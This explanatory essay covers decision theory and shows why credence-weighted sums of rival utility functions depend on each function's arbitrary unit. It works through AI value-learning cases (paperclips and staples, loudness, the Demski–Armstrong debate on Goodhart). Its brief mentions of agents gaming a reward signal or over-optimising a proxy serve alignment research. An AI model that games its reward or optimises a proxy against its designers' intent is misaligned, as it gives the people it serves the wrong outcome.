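# Why probability-weighted sums of utility functions depend on each function's arbitrary scale

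## What do the numbers in a utility function mean?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, so that an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose under risk, and AI researchers use them to state what an artificial agent should pursue.

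An agent may be unsure which utility function is correct. For example, a person may be undecided between two moral theories, or the designers of an AI system may not know how to write down what people value. An obvious approach is to weight each candidate function by its probability of being correct, add the weighted functions together, and choose the option with the highest total. Whether that total means anything depends on what the numbers in each function represent, and they represent less than their precision suggests.

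### From money to preferences

The philosopher Lara Buchak recounts in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that the earliest version of the theory did not use utilities. Blaise Pascal, working out with Pierre Fermat how gamblers should split the stakes of an interrupted game, valued a gamble at its expected payout in money. That rule goes wrong for a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, yet most people would pay only a modest sum to play. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer replied that people should maximise the satisfaction money brings, which grows ever more slowly as wealth rises. Bernoulli proposed measuring this satisfaction by the logarithm of a person's total wealth. On this view, a utility measures an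 amount of satisfaction, much as a number of kilograms measures an amount of weight.

The modern theory starts from preferences instead. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles, because any numbers that rise with the ranking represent it equally well, and different choices of numbers can reverse which gamble has the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the ranking, since that outcome is already the best of the four, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins. To compare gambles, one needs to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

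The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive those distances from preferences over lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one; a sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. Their result needs four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them.

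People do not always choose this way. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so the two preferences together violate independence, and no utility function fits them. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, concludes that the theory is better read as an account of how a rational agent should choose than of how people do choose. That reading suits this problem, where the agent is usually idealised.

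For an agent that does meet the axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a utility function exists. If lottery L gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … the probabilities p₁, p₂, … and lottery M gives them the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, there is a function u such that

the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ≥ q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + …

Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some function in this way has preferences that meet the axioms. The theorem applies even if the agent feels nothing and has never heard of utility. Bonanno points out that asking someone for her utility function would make no sense, though one can work it out from her answers to ordinary questions about gambles.

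### Two free numbers

Most of the trouble with adding utility functions comes from the second part of the theorem, the uniqueness clause. Many functions represent the same preferences, and each is a positive affine transformation of any other. If U is one of these functions, any other can be written as V = aU + b, where a is a positive number and b is a constant.

Replacing a utility function U with V = aU + b, where a is positive, does not change how it ranks lotteries. The probabilities in a lottery add up to one, so the expected value of V is always a times the expected value of U, plus b. Since a and b are the same for every lottery, a lottery with a higher expected value of U also has a higher expected value of V.

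The other direction, that no other kind of change is possible, takes a little more work. Let A be the worst outcome and C the best, and assume the agent is not indifferent between them. By continuity, for every outcome X there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X for certain and a lottery giving C with probability p and A otherwise. This p is a fact about the agent's preferences, and it is the same whichever numbers anyone chooses to write down. Now take any function V that represents those preferences. Since the agent is indifferent, X and the lottery must have equal expected values:

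V(X) = pV(C) + (1 − p)V(A) = V(A) + p[V(C) − V(A)]

Choosing V(A) and V(C) therefore determines every other value of V. If U is a second function representing the same preferences, the same equation holds for U with the same p. Solving U's equation for p and substituting the result into V's equation gives V = aU + b, with a = [V(C) − V(A)] / [U(C) − U(A)]. The constant a is positive because both functions assign C a higher value than A.

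The proof also gives a method for finding someone's utility function. Bonanno counts at most m − 1 questions for m outcomes: one to get the ranking, and one for each outcome between the best and the worst, asking what probability makes the person indifferent.

A traveller is choosing among the encyclopedia's three holiday destinations, Amsterdam (A), Bangkok (B) and Cardiff (C), and likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. If A is set at 0 and C at 1, B must be 0.4. If A is set at 30 and C at 80 instead, B must be 50, which is again 40% of the way from A to C. The second utility function is the first multiplied by 50, plus 30, and both rank every gamble the same way. For example, an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff scores 0.5 against Bangkok's 0.4 on the first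 scale, and 55 against 50 on the second, so the traveller takes the gamble on either scale. If the chance of Cardiff falls to 30%, the scores are 0.3 against 0.4 and 45 against 50, so the traveller chooses Bangkok on either scale.

These two choices are called the zero point, which is the place on the scale that gets the number 0, and the unit, which is how large a step counts as 1. Preferences determine everything else about a utility function.

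### What survives a change of scale

The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales work in the same way. Water freezes at 0 and boils at 100 in Celsius, and freezes at 32 and boils at 212 in Fahrenheit. The scales have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is a positive affine transformation. Such scales are called interval scales because they measure the relative sizes of the intervals between points.

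| | Traveller, first scale | Traveller, second scale | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low point (Amsterdam; freezing water) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 32 |
| Middle point (Bangkok; a hot day) | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 104 |
| High point (Cardiff; boiling water) | 1 | 80 | 100 | 212 |
| How far up the middle point lies | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| High point divided by middle point | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | about 2.04 |

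The order of the points and the ratios of the differences between them are the same on every scale. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is one and a half times the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok, whether the steps are written as 0.6 and 0.4 or as 30 and 20. These ratios are meaningful because they fix the odds at which the traveller would risk a sure Bangkok for a chance of Cardiff.

Ratios of the numbers themselves have no such meaning. It is a mistake to call 40 °C twice as hot as 20 °C, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are written as 104 °F and 68 °F. "Cardiff is two and a half times as good as Bangkok" is the same kind of mistake. The sign of a utility also carries no information. One of Bonanno's exercises gives two functions for the same person's preferences over five outcomes. The first is (44, 170, −10, 26, 98) and the second is (32, 95, 5, 23, 59), which is half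 of the first plus 10. The third outcome is negative in the first function and positive in the second, but it is the worst of the five in both. Buchak makes the general point that features of a utility function that an affine transformation can change, such as its zero point, are not real facts about the agent's utilities.

The size of the numbers has no meaning either, which matters when two functions are combined. The encyclopedia's example has two people who both rank Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff, and who are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities at the same odds. One will go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok, and the aim is to maximize total desirability. If the first person's utilities are written as (0, 0.4, 1) and the second's as (30, 50, 80), the total is 51 when the first person gets Cardiff and 80.4 when the second does, so the second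 should get it. If the two scales are swapped, the first person should get it. Both answers come from the same preferences, so neither is a fact about the two travellers. One of them may love Cardiff while the other only finds it the least bad of the three, and their choices among lotteries would still be identical.

Unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, two people's preferences come with no conversion formula. Anyone can convert a Celsius reading to Fahrenheit and add it to another Fahrenheit reading, because both thermometers measure the same physical quantity and freezing water gives them a shared reference point.

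Philosophers disagree about whether the numbers reflect a deeper quantity. Buchak distinguishes formalists, who hold that a utility function refers to nothing beyond the preferences it summarises, from psychological realists, who hold that it corresponds to something in the mind, such as strength of desire. Bonanno's textbook takes the formalist view that a utility function is a tool for representing a ranking and "nothing more than that". A realist may well be right that one traveller wants Cardiff more than the other does, but showing this would take evidence other than choices among lotteries, because the two travellers make the same ones.

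### An agent with several candidate utility functions

Every agent discussed so far has had one settled set of preferences. Some AI researchers have proposed building agents that start without one. The idea goes back to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* (summarised in *Value Learning*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI). Dewey worried about agents that maximise a fixed reward signal. Designers may specify the reward badly, or the agent may find a way to collect it without doing what they wanted, and in either case a more capable agent will be better at getting the wrong thing. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on what the agent has observed. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same approach as a probability distribution over values, which the agent updates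 as it gets new information.

A second motive would remain even if the designers made no mistakes. In *Loudness*, a technical note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) consider a very capable AI whose goal is roughly to do what humanity would have decided if people were smarter and had thought for longer. Even if someone manages to write that goal down formally, the AI still has to work out what people would have decided, and it will probably never be certain.

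Each candidate for the correct utility function is a value hypothesis, and the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis is its credence in it. For any one hypothesis there is no difficulty about how to act, since Fallenstein and Stiennon assume that the preferences it describes meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The difficulty is what to do when the hypotheses disagree. The natural proposal borrows the ordinary rule for uncertainty about facts, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states as choosing the act with the highest credence-weighted average utility. Applied to values, with hypotheses u₁, …, uₙ and credences c₁, …, cₙ that add up to one, the rule is to maximise

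W(x) = c₁u₁(x) + c₂u₂(x) + … + cₙuₙ(x)

This sum is the mixture.

Fallenstein and Stiennon use a slightly more general setup, in which the AI can be unsure about both facts and values. There is a set of possible worlds, each with a probability. In each world, exactly one value hypothesis is correct, and each strategy available to the AI leads to some outcome. To score a strategy, the AI finds the utility of its outcome in each world under the hypothesis that is correct there, then averages these utilities, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. The AI's actions can change the outcomes but not which hypothesis is correct. A strategy is a full plan covering every situation the AI might meet, so it can begin with a question to a human and make later steps depend on the answer. If the AI already knows what outcome each strategy leads to and is unsure only about values, the average reduces to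 the mixture above.

Their toy example is an AI that does not know whether it should maximise the number of paperclips in the universe or the number of staples. Say it has credence 0.6 in paperclips and 0.4 in staples, and can either make 100 paperclips and 20 staples or make 30 paperclips and 110 staples. The first plan scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. The second scores 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 110 = 62, so the AI makes mostly paperclips. The calculation treats one paperclip under the first hypothesis as worth as much as one staple under the second, but neither the credences nor the two sets of preferences determine how their values compare.

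## Why does adding up rival utility functions need a scale that none of them supplies?

The AI with credence 0.6 in paperclips and 0.4 in staples chose to make mostly paperclips, but only because the calculation counted a staple as one paperclip. If a staple counts as two, the plan with 100 paperclips and 20 staples scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, while the plan with 30 paperclips and 110 staples scores 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 220 = 106, so the AI makes mostly staples. Its choice switches when a staple is worth 7/6 of a paperclip. An agent that cared only about staples would behave the same whether a staple counted as one paperclip or two.

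### Effective weights

The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Take n value hypotheses with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ and credences c₁, …, cₙ. Replacing each uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive, leaves the preferences under every hypothesis as they were. The mixture becomes

W(x) = c₁[a₁u₁(x) + b₁] + … + cₙ[aₙuₙ(x) + bₙ]

or, with the constants collected at the end,

W(x) = c₁a₁u₁(x) + … + cₙaₙuₙ(x) + (c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ)

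The final bracket does not contain x, so it adds the same amount to every option's score and cannot change the options' order, provided that the agent's choice does not affect the credences. The ranking therefore depends only on the products cᵢaᵢ, which are the effective weights of the hypotheses. Doubling a hypothesis's unit has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its credence relative to the others.

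Multiplying all the effective weights by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged, so only their n − 1 independent ratios matter. The credences cᵢ are fixed, but the ratios between the units aᵢ can be any positive numbers. Setting each aᵢ to wᵢ/cᵢ therefore gives the hypotheses any chosen positive effective weights w₁, …, wₙ. The exception is a hypothesis with a credence of exactly zero, whose effective weight is zero whatever its unit.

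*Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, a LessWrong post, describes the problem as a confusion between utility functions and utility classes. A utility class is the set of all functions that represent the same preferences. Although two functions can be added, adding two classes has no definite meaning, because the sum's ranking of the options can depend on which function is chosen from each class.

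### A burger or a salad

A diner has credence 0.7 that eating meat is fine and 0.3 that it is wrong. If it is fine, the burger is the better lunch, with a utility of 1 against 0 for the salad. If it is wrong, the salad is better, with a utility of k against 0 for the burger, where k is positive. Weighted by credence, the burger scores 0.7 and the salad scores 0.3k. The two are equal when k is 7/3, or about 2.33. If k is 2, the salad scores 0.6 and the diner orders the burger. If k is 3, the salad scores 0.9 and the diner orders it.

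The number k is how much a burger matters if meat is wrong, relative to how much a dull lunch matters if meat is fine. Neither set of preferences contains this comparison. A large k may well be right, since wrongdoing seems to matter more than lunch, but choosing it requires a further judgement about how the two hypotheses compare.

The choice of k also sets how likely it must be that eating meat is wrong before the diner gives it up. If the diner has credence q that eating meat is wrong, the two lunches tie when 1 − q = qk, or q = 1/(1 + k). The diner switches to salad once q passes 50% if k is 1, but once q passes 1% if k is 99.

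### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon derive the same result in their possible-worlds setup, where the agent is unsure about facts as well as values, and they give the combined weight a name. Write P(ω) for the probability of world ω, u for the utility function that is correct there, and q(ω, s) for the outcome of strategy s in that world. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest value of

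Σ P(ω) · u(q(ω, s))

where Σ means adding up over all the worlds.

The derivation starts by separating the size of each utility function from its shape. Let low(u) and high(u) be the function's lowest and highest values over all outcomes, and define

scale(u) = high(u) − low(u)

norm(u)(q) = [u(q) − low(u)] / scale(u)

The function norm(u) represents the same preferences as u, but its worst outcome always gets 0 and its best always gets 1. (If u gives every outcome the same number, the formula would divide by zero, so norm(u) is simply 0 everywhere.) Rearranging the definition gives u = scale(u) · norm(u) + low(u). Putting this into the agent's sum splits it in two:

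Σ P(ω) · scale(u) · norm(u)(q(ω, s)) + Σ P(ω) · low(u)

No strategy changes the second sum, so the agent can ignore it. It can also divide the first sum by the total Z = Σ P(ω) · scale(u), which is the same positive number for every strategy as long as the agent takes at least one non-constant utility function seriously. Now define

P̃(ω) = P(ω) · scale(u) / Z

Like probabilities, these new numbers are never negative and add up to one. The agent behaves exactly as if P̃ gave the probabilities of the worlds and every utility function ran from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and Stiennon define a hypothesis's loudness as the sum of P̃ over all the worlds in which that hypothesis is correct. When the agent is unsure only about values, the loudness of hypothesis i is cᵢ · scale(uᵢ), divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

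The rescaling changes how much weight each hypothesis gets, but not the relative probabilities the agent assigns to worlds where the same hypothesis is correct. It multiplies the probabilities of all those worlds by the same factor, so if one was three times as likely as another before the rescaling, it still is afterwards.

The diner's two scales are 1 and k, so the hypothesis that meat is wrong has a loudness of 0.3k / (0.7 + 0.3k).

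| k | Credence that meat is wrong | Loudness of "meat is wrong" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Burger |
| 7/3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.79 | Salad |
| 99 | 0.3 | 0.98 | Salad |

A diner with k = 99 acts like someone with equal stakes who is 98% sure that eating meat is wrong, even though the diner's credence is 0.3, as it is in every row.

Loudness cannot be interpreted as a degree of belief because it also depends on the rule used to normalise the functions. At k = 7/3, the two hypotheses have loudness 1/2 each. Suppose a different rule gave the meat-is-wrong function a range of 2 instead of 1. Describing the same behaviour would then require lowering that hypothesis's loudness to 1/3 and raising the other's to 2/3, even though the diner's beliefs had not changed.

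Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that specifying both a credence and a particular utility function for each hypothesis is redundant, since one loudness per hypothesis captures everything that affects the agent's decisions. They consider the objection that credences mean something on their own, so designers could choose credences and units separately and then multiply. They grant that people have intuitions about how likely a hypothesis is, but intuitions about units are much less certain because they require comparing the strength of preferences across hypotheses. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2014 doctoral thesis that intuition often supports such comparisons, but Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that it always does. They think the problem is worse when an AI is trying to learn another agent's utility function, because the function then only summarizes that agent's choices,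 and there is no reason to suppose that its preferences would be "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another.

### How little the credences rule out

If each utility function's units can be chosen freely, credences rule out only plainly wasteful policies.

A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. An agent that maximises a mixture with positive effective weights always chooses an efficient policy, because any such alternative would have a higher total. Conversely, if there are finitely many options and the agent may choose among them at random, every efficient policy maximises the mixture for some set of positive effective weights. Scaling each utility function by wᵢ/cᵢ gives it effective weight wᵢ, so every efficient policy maximises the mixture under some choice of units, whatever the nonzero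 credences are.

Suppose the diner's menu also has an omelette, which lies 60% of the way from worst to best if meat is fine and 70% of the way if meat is wrong. With k as the unit again, the burger scores 0.7, the omelette 0.42 + 0.21k and the salad 0.3k. The burger scores highest if k is below 4/3, the omelette if k is between 4/3 and 14/3, and the salad if k is above 14/3. Raising the credence that meat is fine from 0.7 to 0.99 moves these boundaries to about 57 and 198, but each lunch still scores highest for some values of k.

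Without randomisation, an option can be efficient even though no weights select it. Suppose a cheese sandwich replaces the omelette on the menu and lies 40% of the way up the scale under each hypothesis. Neither the burger nor the salad beats it under both hypotheses, so it is efficient. But with effective weights w₁ and w₂ it scores 0.4(w₁ + w₂), which is always less than the larger of w₁ and w₂, the score of the better of the other two dishes. If the diner may toss a coin between the burger and the salad, the toss has an expected value of 0.5 under each hypothesis, so the sandwich is no longer efficient. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explicitly assume that the agent can pick one of several policies at random at the start and then follow it for good.

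Van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, prove the converse for payoffs to several people, and the same geometry applies to several hypotheses. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with one coordinate for its expected utility under each hypothesis. A finite set of options and all the lotteries over them fill a flat-sided shape called a polytope. With two hypotheses, the points at least as good as an efficient point on both coordinates form a quadrant with its corner at that point. Efficiency means that the quadrant and the polytope share only the corner, so a straight line can pass between them that touches the quadrant only there. The slope of the line gives the weights, and the efficient point has the highest weighted sum of any point in the polytope. Both weights must be positive. If one were zero or negative, moving up on its coordinate would not increase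 the weighted sum, so another point of the quadrant would lie on the line or on the polytope's side of it, which the choice of line rules out. With more hypotheses, a flat surface replaces the line.

The result needs the set of achievable points to have flat sides. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives the example of a disc of radius 1, where the point (1, 0) is efficient but maximises only the sum that gives the second coordinate no weight. Shrinking the second weight still brings the chosen point as close to (1, 0) as one likes. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that generalises this: every efficient point is a limit of points that maximise sums with positive weights. Having infinitely many options therefore makes little practical difference, because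 extreme enough units still bring the agent arbitrarily close to any efficient policy.

### Dividing a budget

The harm from a wrong unit depends on how quickly each goal's value levels off as it gets more resources. Suppose the paperclip and staple AI has 1,000 kg of steel to divide. If both utilities are linear, every kilogram adds the same amount, so all the steel goes to the goal with the higher effective weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give all 1,000 kg to paperclips, and so do weights of 0.51 and 0.49. If a change of unit multiplies the staple utilities by 1.6, the effective weight for staples rises from 0.4 to 0.64, which is above the 0.6 for paperclips, and all the steel goes to staples.

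Now suppose each utility is the logarithm of the steel its goal receives. If x kilograms go to paperclips, the AI maximises

w₁ ln x + w₂ ln(1000 − x)

At the best split, moving a little steel in either direction gains nothing, so w₁/x = w₂/(1000 − x). Solving for x gives paperclips a fraction w₁/(w₁ + w₂) of the steel, which is their share of the total effective weight. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal units, paperclips get 600 kg and staples get 400 kg. Raising the staple unit to 1.6 changes the split to about 484 and 516 kg. The same change moved the entire budget in the linear case, but here it moves about 116 kg.

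An all-or-nothing result can be correct. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot in a row of squares that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One gives a reward for each turn at the left end and the other for each turn at the right end. If the left-hand function is even slightly more probable, the robot goes left and stays there for ever. Armstrong argues that this policy is good by the standards of both functions, judged before anyone knows which will be more probable. Each has an even chance of being the one the robot follows, and a robot that moves back and forth between the ends wastes turns in the middle. In Armstrong's view, the result seems wrong because people's values have diminishing returns. Few people would give up all fun for twice as much friendship. If both rewards have even very mildly diminishing returns, the robot keeps returning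 to both ends.

A commenter on Armstrong's post related this to the shape of the efficient frontier, the curve formed by the efficient policies. If the frontier is straight, changing the scales only moves the point at which the agent switches from one extreme policy to the other. If it bulges outwards, as it does with logarithmic utilities, only very unequal effective weights produce extreme policies.

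Diminishing returns make a small error in the units less harmful, but a large error still does harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, whose true value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each extra unit of either one takes twice as many resources as the last. Neth uses the example to show what happens when an optimiser ignores beauty. The table shows what happens when the optimiser includes beauty but gives it too small a unit.

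| Unit given to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Half the correct unit | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| A tenth | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| A twentieth or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the unit is half the correct size, the optimiser loses less than 3% of the achievable value. If it is a tenth of the correct size, an optimiser that starts with happiness and beauty at 3 each, for a true value of 6, ends with a true value below 6. At a twentieth, the result is the same as if the optimiser's objective left out beauty entirely.

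### Demski and Armstrong on mixtures of proxies

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI, the worry is that a utility function may match people's values well enough in ordinary situations but diverge from them when a capable agent maximises it. Armstrong had argued that an agent can avoid this by maximising a mixture of candidate functions that properly represents its uncertainty about which is right. The AI researcher Abram Demski disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), arguing that if every candidate is a somewhat inaccurate proxy, so is their weighted sum. The sum may be closer to the truth, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it differs from the candidates only in degree.

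According to Demski, a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one utility function off against the others. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.3 therefore doesn't necessarily get 30% of the resources. The logarithmic budget, where shares equal weights, is a special case. Suppose every utility function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. An outcome that is perfect by the true function and worthless by all the others scores w, and the reverse outcome scores 1 − w. If w is below 1/2 and both outcomes are available, the agent prefers the second, where the true function is at its minimum.

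A weight above 1/2 gives the true function some protection. The agent can always get a weighted total of at least w by satisfying the true function completely, so any option it chooses must score at least 2 − 1/w on that function. That is 1/3 for a weight of 0.6 and 8/9 for a weight of 0.9. But the weight in this bound is the function's loudness, which is its credence times the size of its unit, as a share of the total for all the functions. A function with high credence can therefore still have a low weight. If the true hypothesis has credence 0.9 but a unit one tenth the size of its rivals', its loudness is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 0.47, which is too low for the bound to protect it.

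Demski did not expect the worst case to be typical. A hypothesis usually gets a high weight because it fits human intuitions or behaviour, so the hypotheses with the highest weights should agree about a good deal. But Demski knew of no proof that they agree enough.

Armstrong replied in the comments that the 1/2 threshold applies only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If losing some essential ingredient makes the true function fall steeply, an agent that takes this into account will avoid the loss even when the function has a modest weight. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an earlier post by Armstrong, gives an example in which an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the rest, but not which 100. Some of the uncertain variables are "stiff",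 meaning that raising them takes 40 times as much of the budget.

If the utility function is the average of the variables people care about, the agent favours the five it is sure they care about and leaves the stiff ones, which are hard to raise, near zero. If the function is the lowest of those variables, a single neglected one lowers the whole score, so the agent raises all the easy variables equally. Once there are about 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent has to raise those too.

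Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed, but hesitated to make it about resources. Demski pointed out that with equal weights on paperclips and staples, nothing pushes the agent to satisfy both hypotheses. It could make a hybrid that works as either, but if the hybrid takes much more material, the agent will gamble on one product. At equal effective weights, this happens once a hybrid needs more than twice the material of a plain paperclip or staple, since each hybrid counts under both hypotheses.

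Demski also mentioned a rule that would never sacrifice one hypothesis completely: raise each utility to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the utilities' logarithms, as in the steel budget. Multiplying one utility function by a constant multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking. But the rule needs a meaningful zero for each function, which preferences do not determine either, and Demski expected it to have other problems.

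In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that designers can be imprecise about some of the numbers. The post distinguishes three kinds of variable: those that are simply valuable, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that are disastrous when they go wrong, such as suffering. Getting a constant wrong multiplies part of the utility function by some factor, which Armstrong considers minor next to a penalty that grows exponentially. If the penalty for suffering is ten times too small, the agent reacts as if there were about 2.3 fewer steps of suffering, because e^2.3 is roughly 10. Leaving out a variable, or treating a necessary one as simply valuable, does far more damage, because the agent may give it up entirely. This argument only works if the functions already contain steep penalties. The paperclip and staple functions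 have none, and a 17% error in the unit was enough to reverse the AI's plan.

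## Why can the same credences favour either side, depending on what is counted as one unit?

The diner's lunch depended on k, the unit for "meat is wrong", and neither hypothesis's preferences determined k. We can fix k by choosing an anchor, which is a familiar good that counts as one unit whichever hypothesis is true, and measuring everything else against it. But two equally familiar anchors can set k differently enough that the same credences support opposite decisions.

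Brian Tomasik gives an example in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and one human are about to suffer a temporary pain. One button spares the human, another spares both elephants, and only one of them can be pressed. The person at the buttons has credence 1/2 that every animal counts equally and credence 1/2 that each counts in proportion to its neurons. An elephant is assumed to have a quarter as many neurons as a human. (This comes from an outdated estimate, which Tomasik keeps so that the example still works.)

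When sparing the human counts as 1, sparing the two elephants is worth 2 if animals count equally and 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 if neurons count. The average is 5/4, which favours sparing the elephants. When sparing the two elephants counts as 1 instead, sparing the human is worth 1/2 if animals count equally and 2 if neurons count. The average is again 5/4, which now favours sparing the human.

The reversal is named after a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one envelope reasons that the other is equally likely to contain double or half as much, which averages 5/4 of the amount in hand, so they should swap. After swapping, they can use the same reasoning to conclude that they should swap back.

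In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, Chris_Leong (2019) asked whether an agent that might discover apples to be twice as valuable could simply pretend that it might receive twice as many apples. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant answered that it could, but only after choosing a scale. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 that a human life and a chicken's life are equally valuable, and credence 1/2 that the human life is a million times more valuable. If a human is worth 1 under both hypotheses, a chicken is worth 0.5000005 on average, so a human is worth about 2 chickens. If a chicken is worth 1 under both, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens. An agent choosing between one human and 1,000 chickens will therefore value the chickens about 500 times as much as the human if the human is the unit, and the human about 500 times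 as much as the chickens if a chicken is the unit.

### What changes between the two calculations

The elephant case is small enough to set out in full.

| | Human, if human = 1 | Two elephants, if human = 1 | Human, if elephants = 1 | Two elephants, if elephants = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals count equally | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neurons count | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 5/4 | 5/4 | 1 |

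Moving from the human scale to the elephant scale halves every number in the equal-count row and doubles every number in the neuron row, so the neuron hypothesis's numbers become four times as large relative to the equal-count hypothesis's. This is the same as staying on the human scale and changing the effective weights from 1/2 each to 1/5 for the equal-count hypothesis and 4/5 for the neuron hypothesis.

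Someone who counts the human as 1 assumes that sparing a human matters equally under both hypotheses, while someone who counts the elephants as 1 assumes this about sparing the elephants. These assumptions can't both be true, because the value of sparing the human relative to sparing the elephants differs between the hypotheses.

The reversal is possible because the average of a ratio's inverse is not the inverse of its average. If a ratio is equally likely to be a or b, multiplying its average by the average of its inverse gives

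[(a + b)/2] × [(1/a + 1/b)/2] = (2 + a/b + b/a)/4

For positive numbers, a/b + b/a is greater than 2 unless a and b are equal, so the product of the two averages is greater than 1. Both averages can therefore be above 1, as they are for the elephants. The same arithmetic applies to exchange rates. In an example from *Means in money exchange operations* (2021), a British analyst records the price of a dollar in pounds while an American records the price of a pound in dollars. Neither can work out the other's average from their own alone, unless the rate never moved.

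A reversal also requires the hypotheses to rank the options differently. If both ranked the elephants first, the elephants would win with either anchor. The range of credences over which the choice of anchor determines the winner depends on how far apart the ratios are. Let q be the credence that animals count equally. On the human scale, the elephants score 2q + (1 − q)/2, which exceeds the human's score of 1 when q is above 1/3. On the elephant scale, the human scores q/2 + 2(1 − q), which exceeds the elephants' score of 1 when q is below 2/3. The choice of anchor therefore determines the winner when q is between 1/3 and 2/3. In the choice between one human and 1,000 chickens, it does so for every q from about 0.1% to 99.9%.

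The problem arises within one person's preferences as well as in comparisons between species. Tomasik quotes a 2013 example from the writer AlexMennen about someone who prefers C to B and B to A. This person gives equal credence to C being 2 times and 10 times as far above A as B is. They must choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1, the lottery scores 1.2 and beats B. If A is set to 0 and C to 1, B scores 0.3 and beats the lottery, which scores 0.2.

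In another of Tomasik's cases, Jim has a happy childhood and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. One moral theory holds that his happiness outweighs his suffering ten to one, and another holds the reverse. If the happiness counts as 10 under both theories, the suffering counts as 1 or 100, and at equal credences the expected value of Jim's life is −40.5. If the suffering instead counts as 1 under both theories, the happiness counts as 10 or 0.1, and the expected value is +4.05, so whether his life comes out good or bad overall depends on which quantity is held fixed.

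### Facts and values

When the uncertainty is only about facts, the reversal has a solution. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces one form of the envelope argument to a unit that changes between outcomes. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, swapping either gains or loses $50. Calling the outcomes "double" and "half" hides this, because the amount doubled is $50 and the amount halved is $100.

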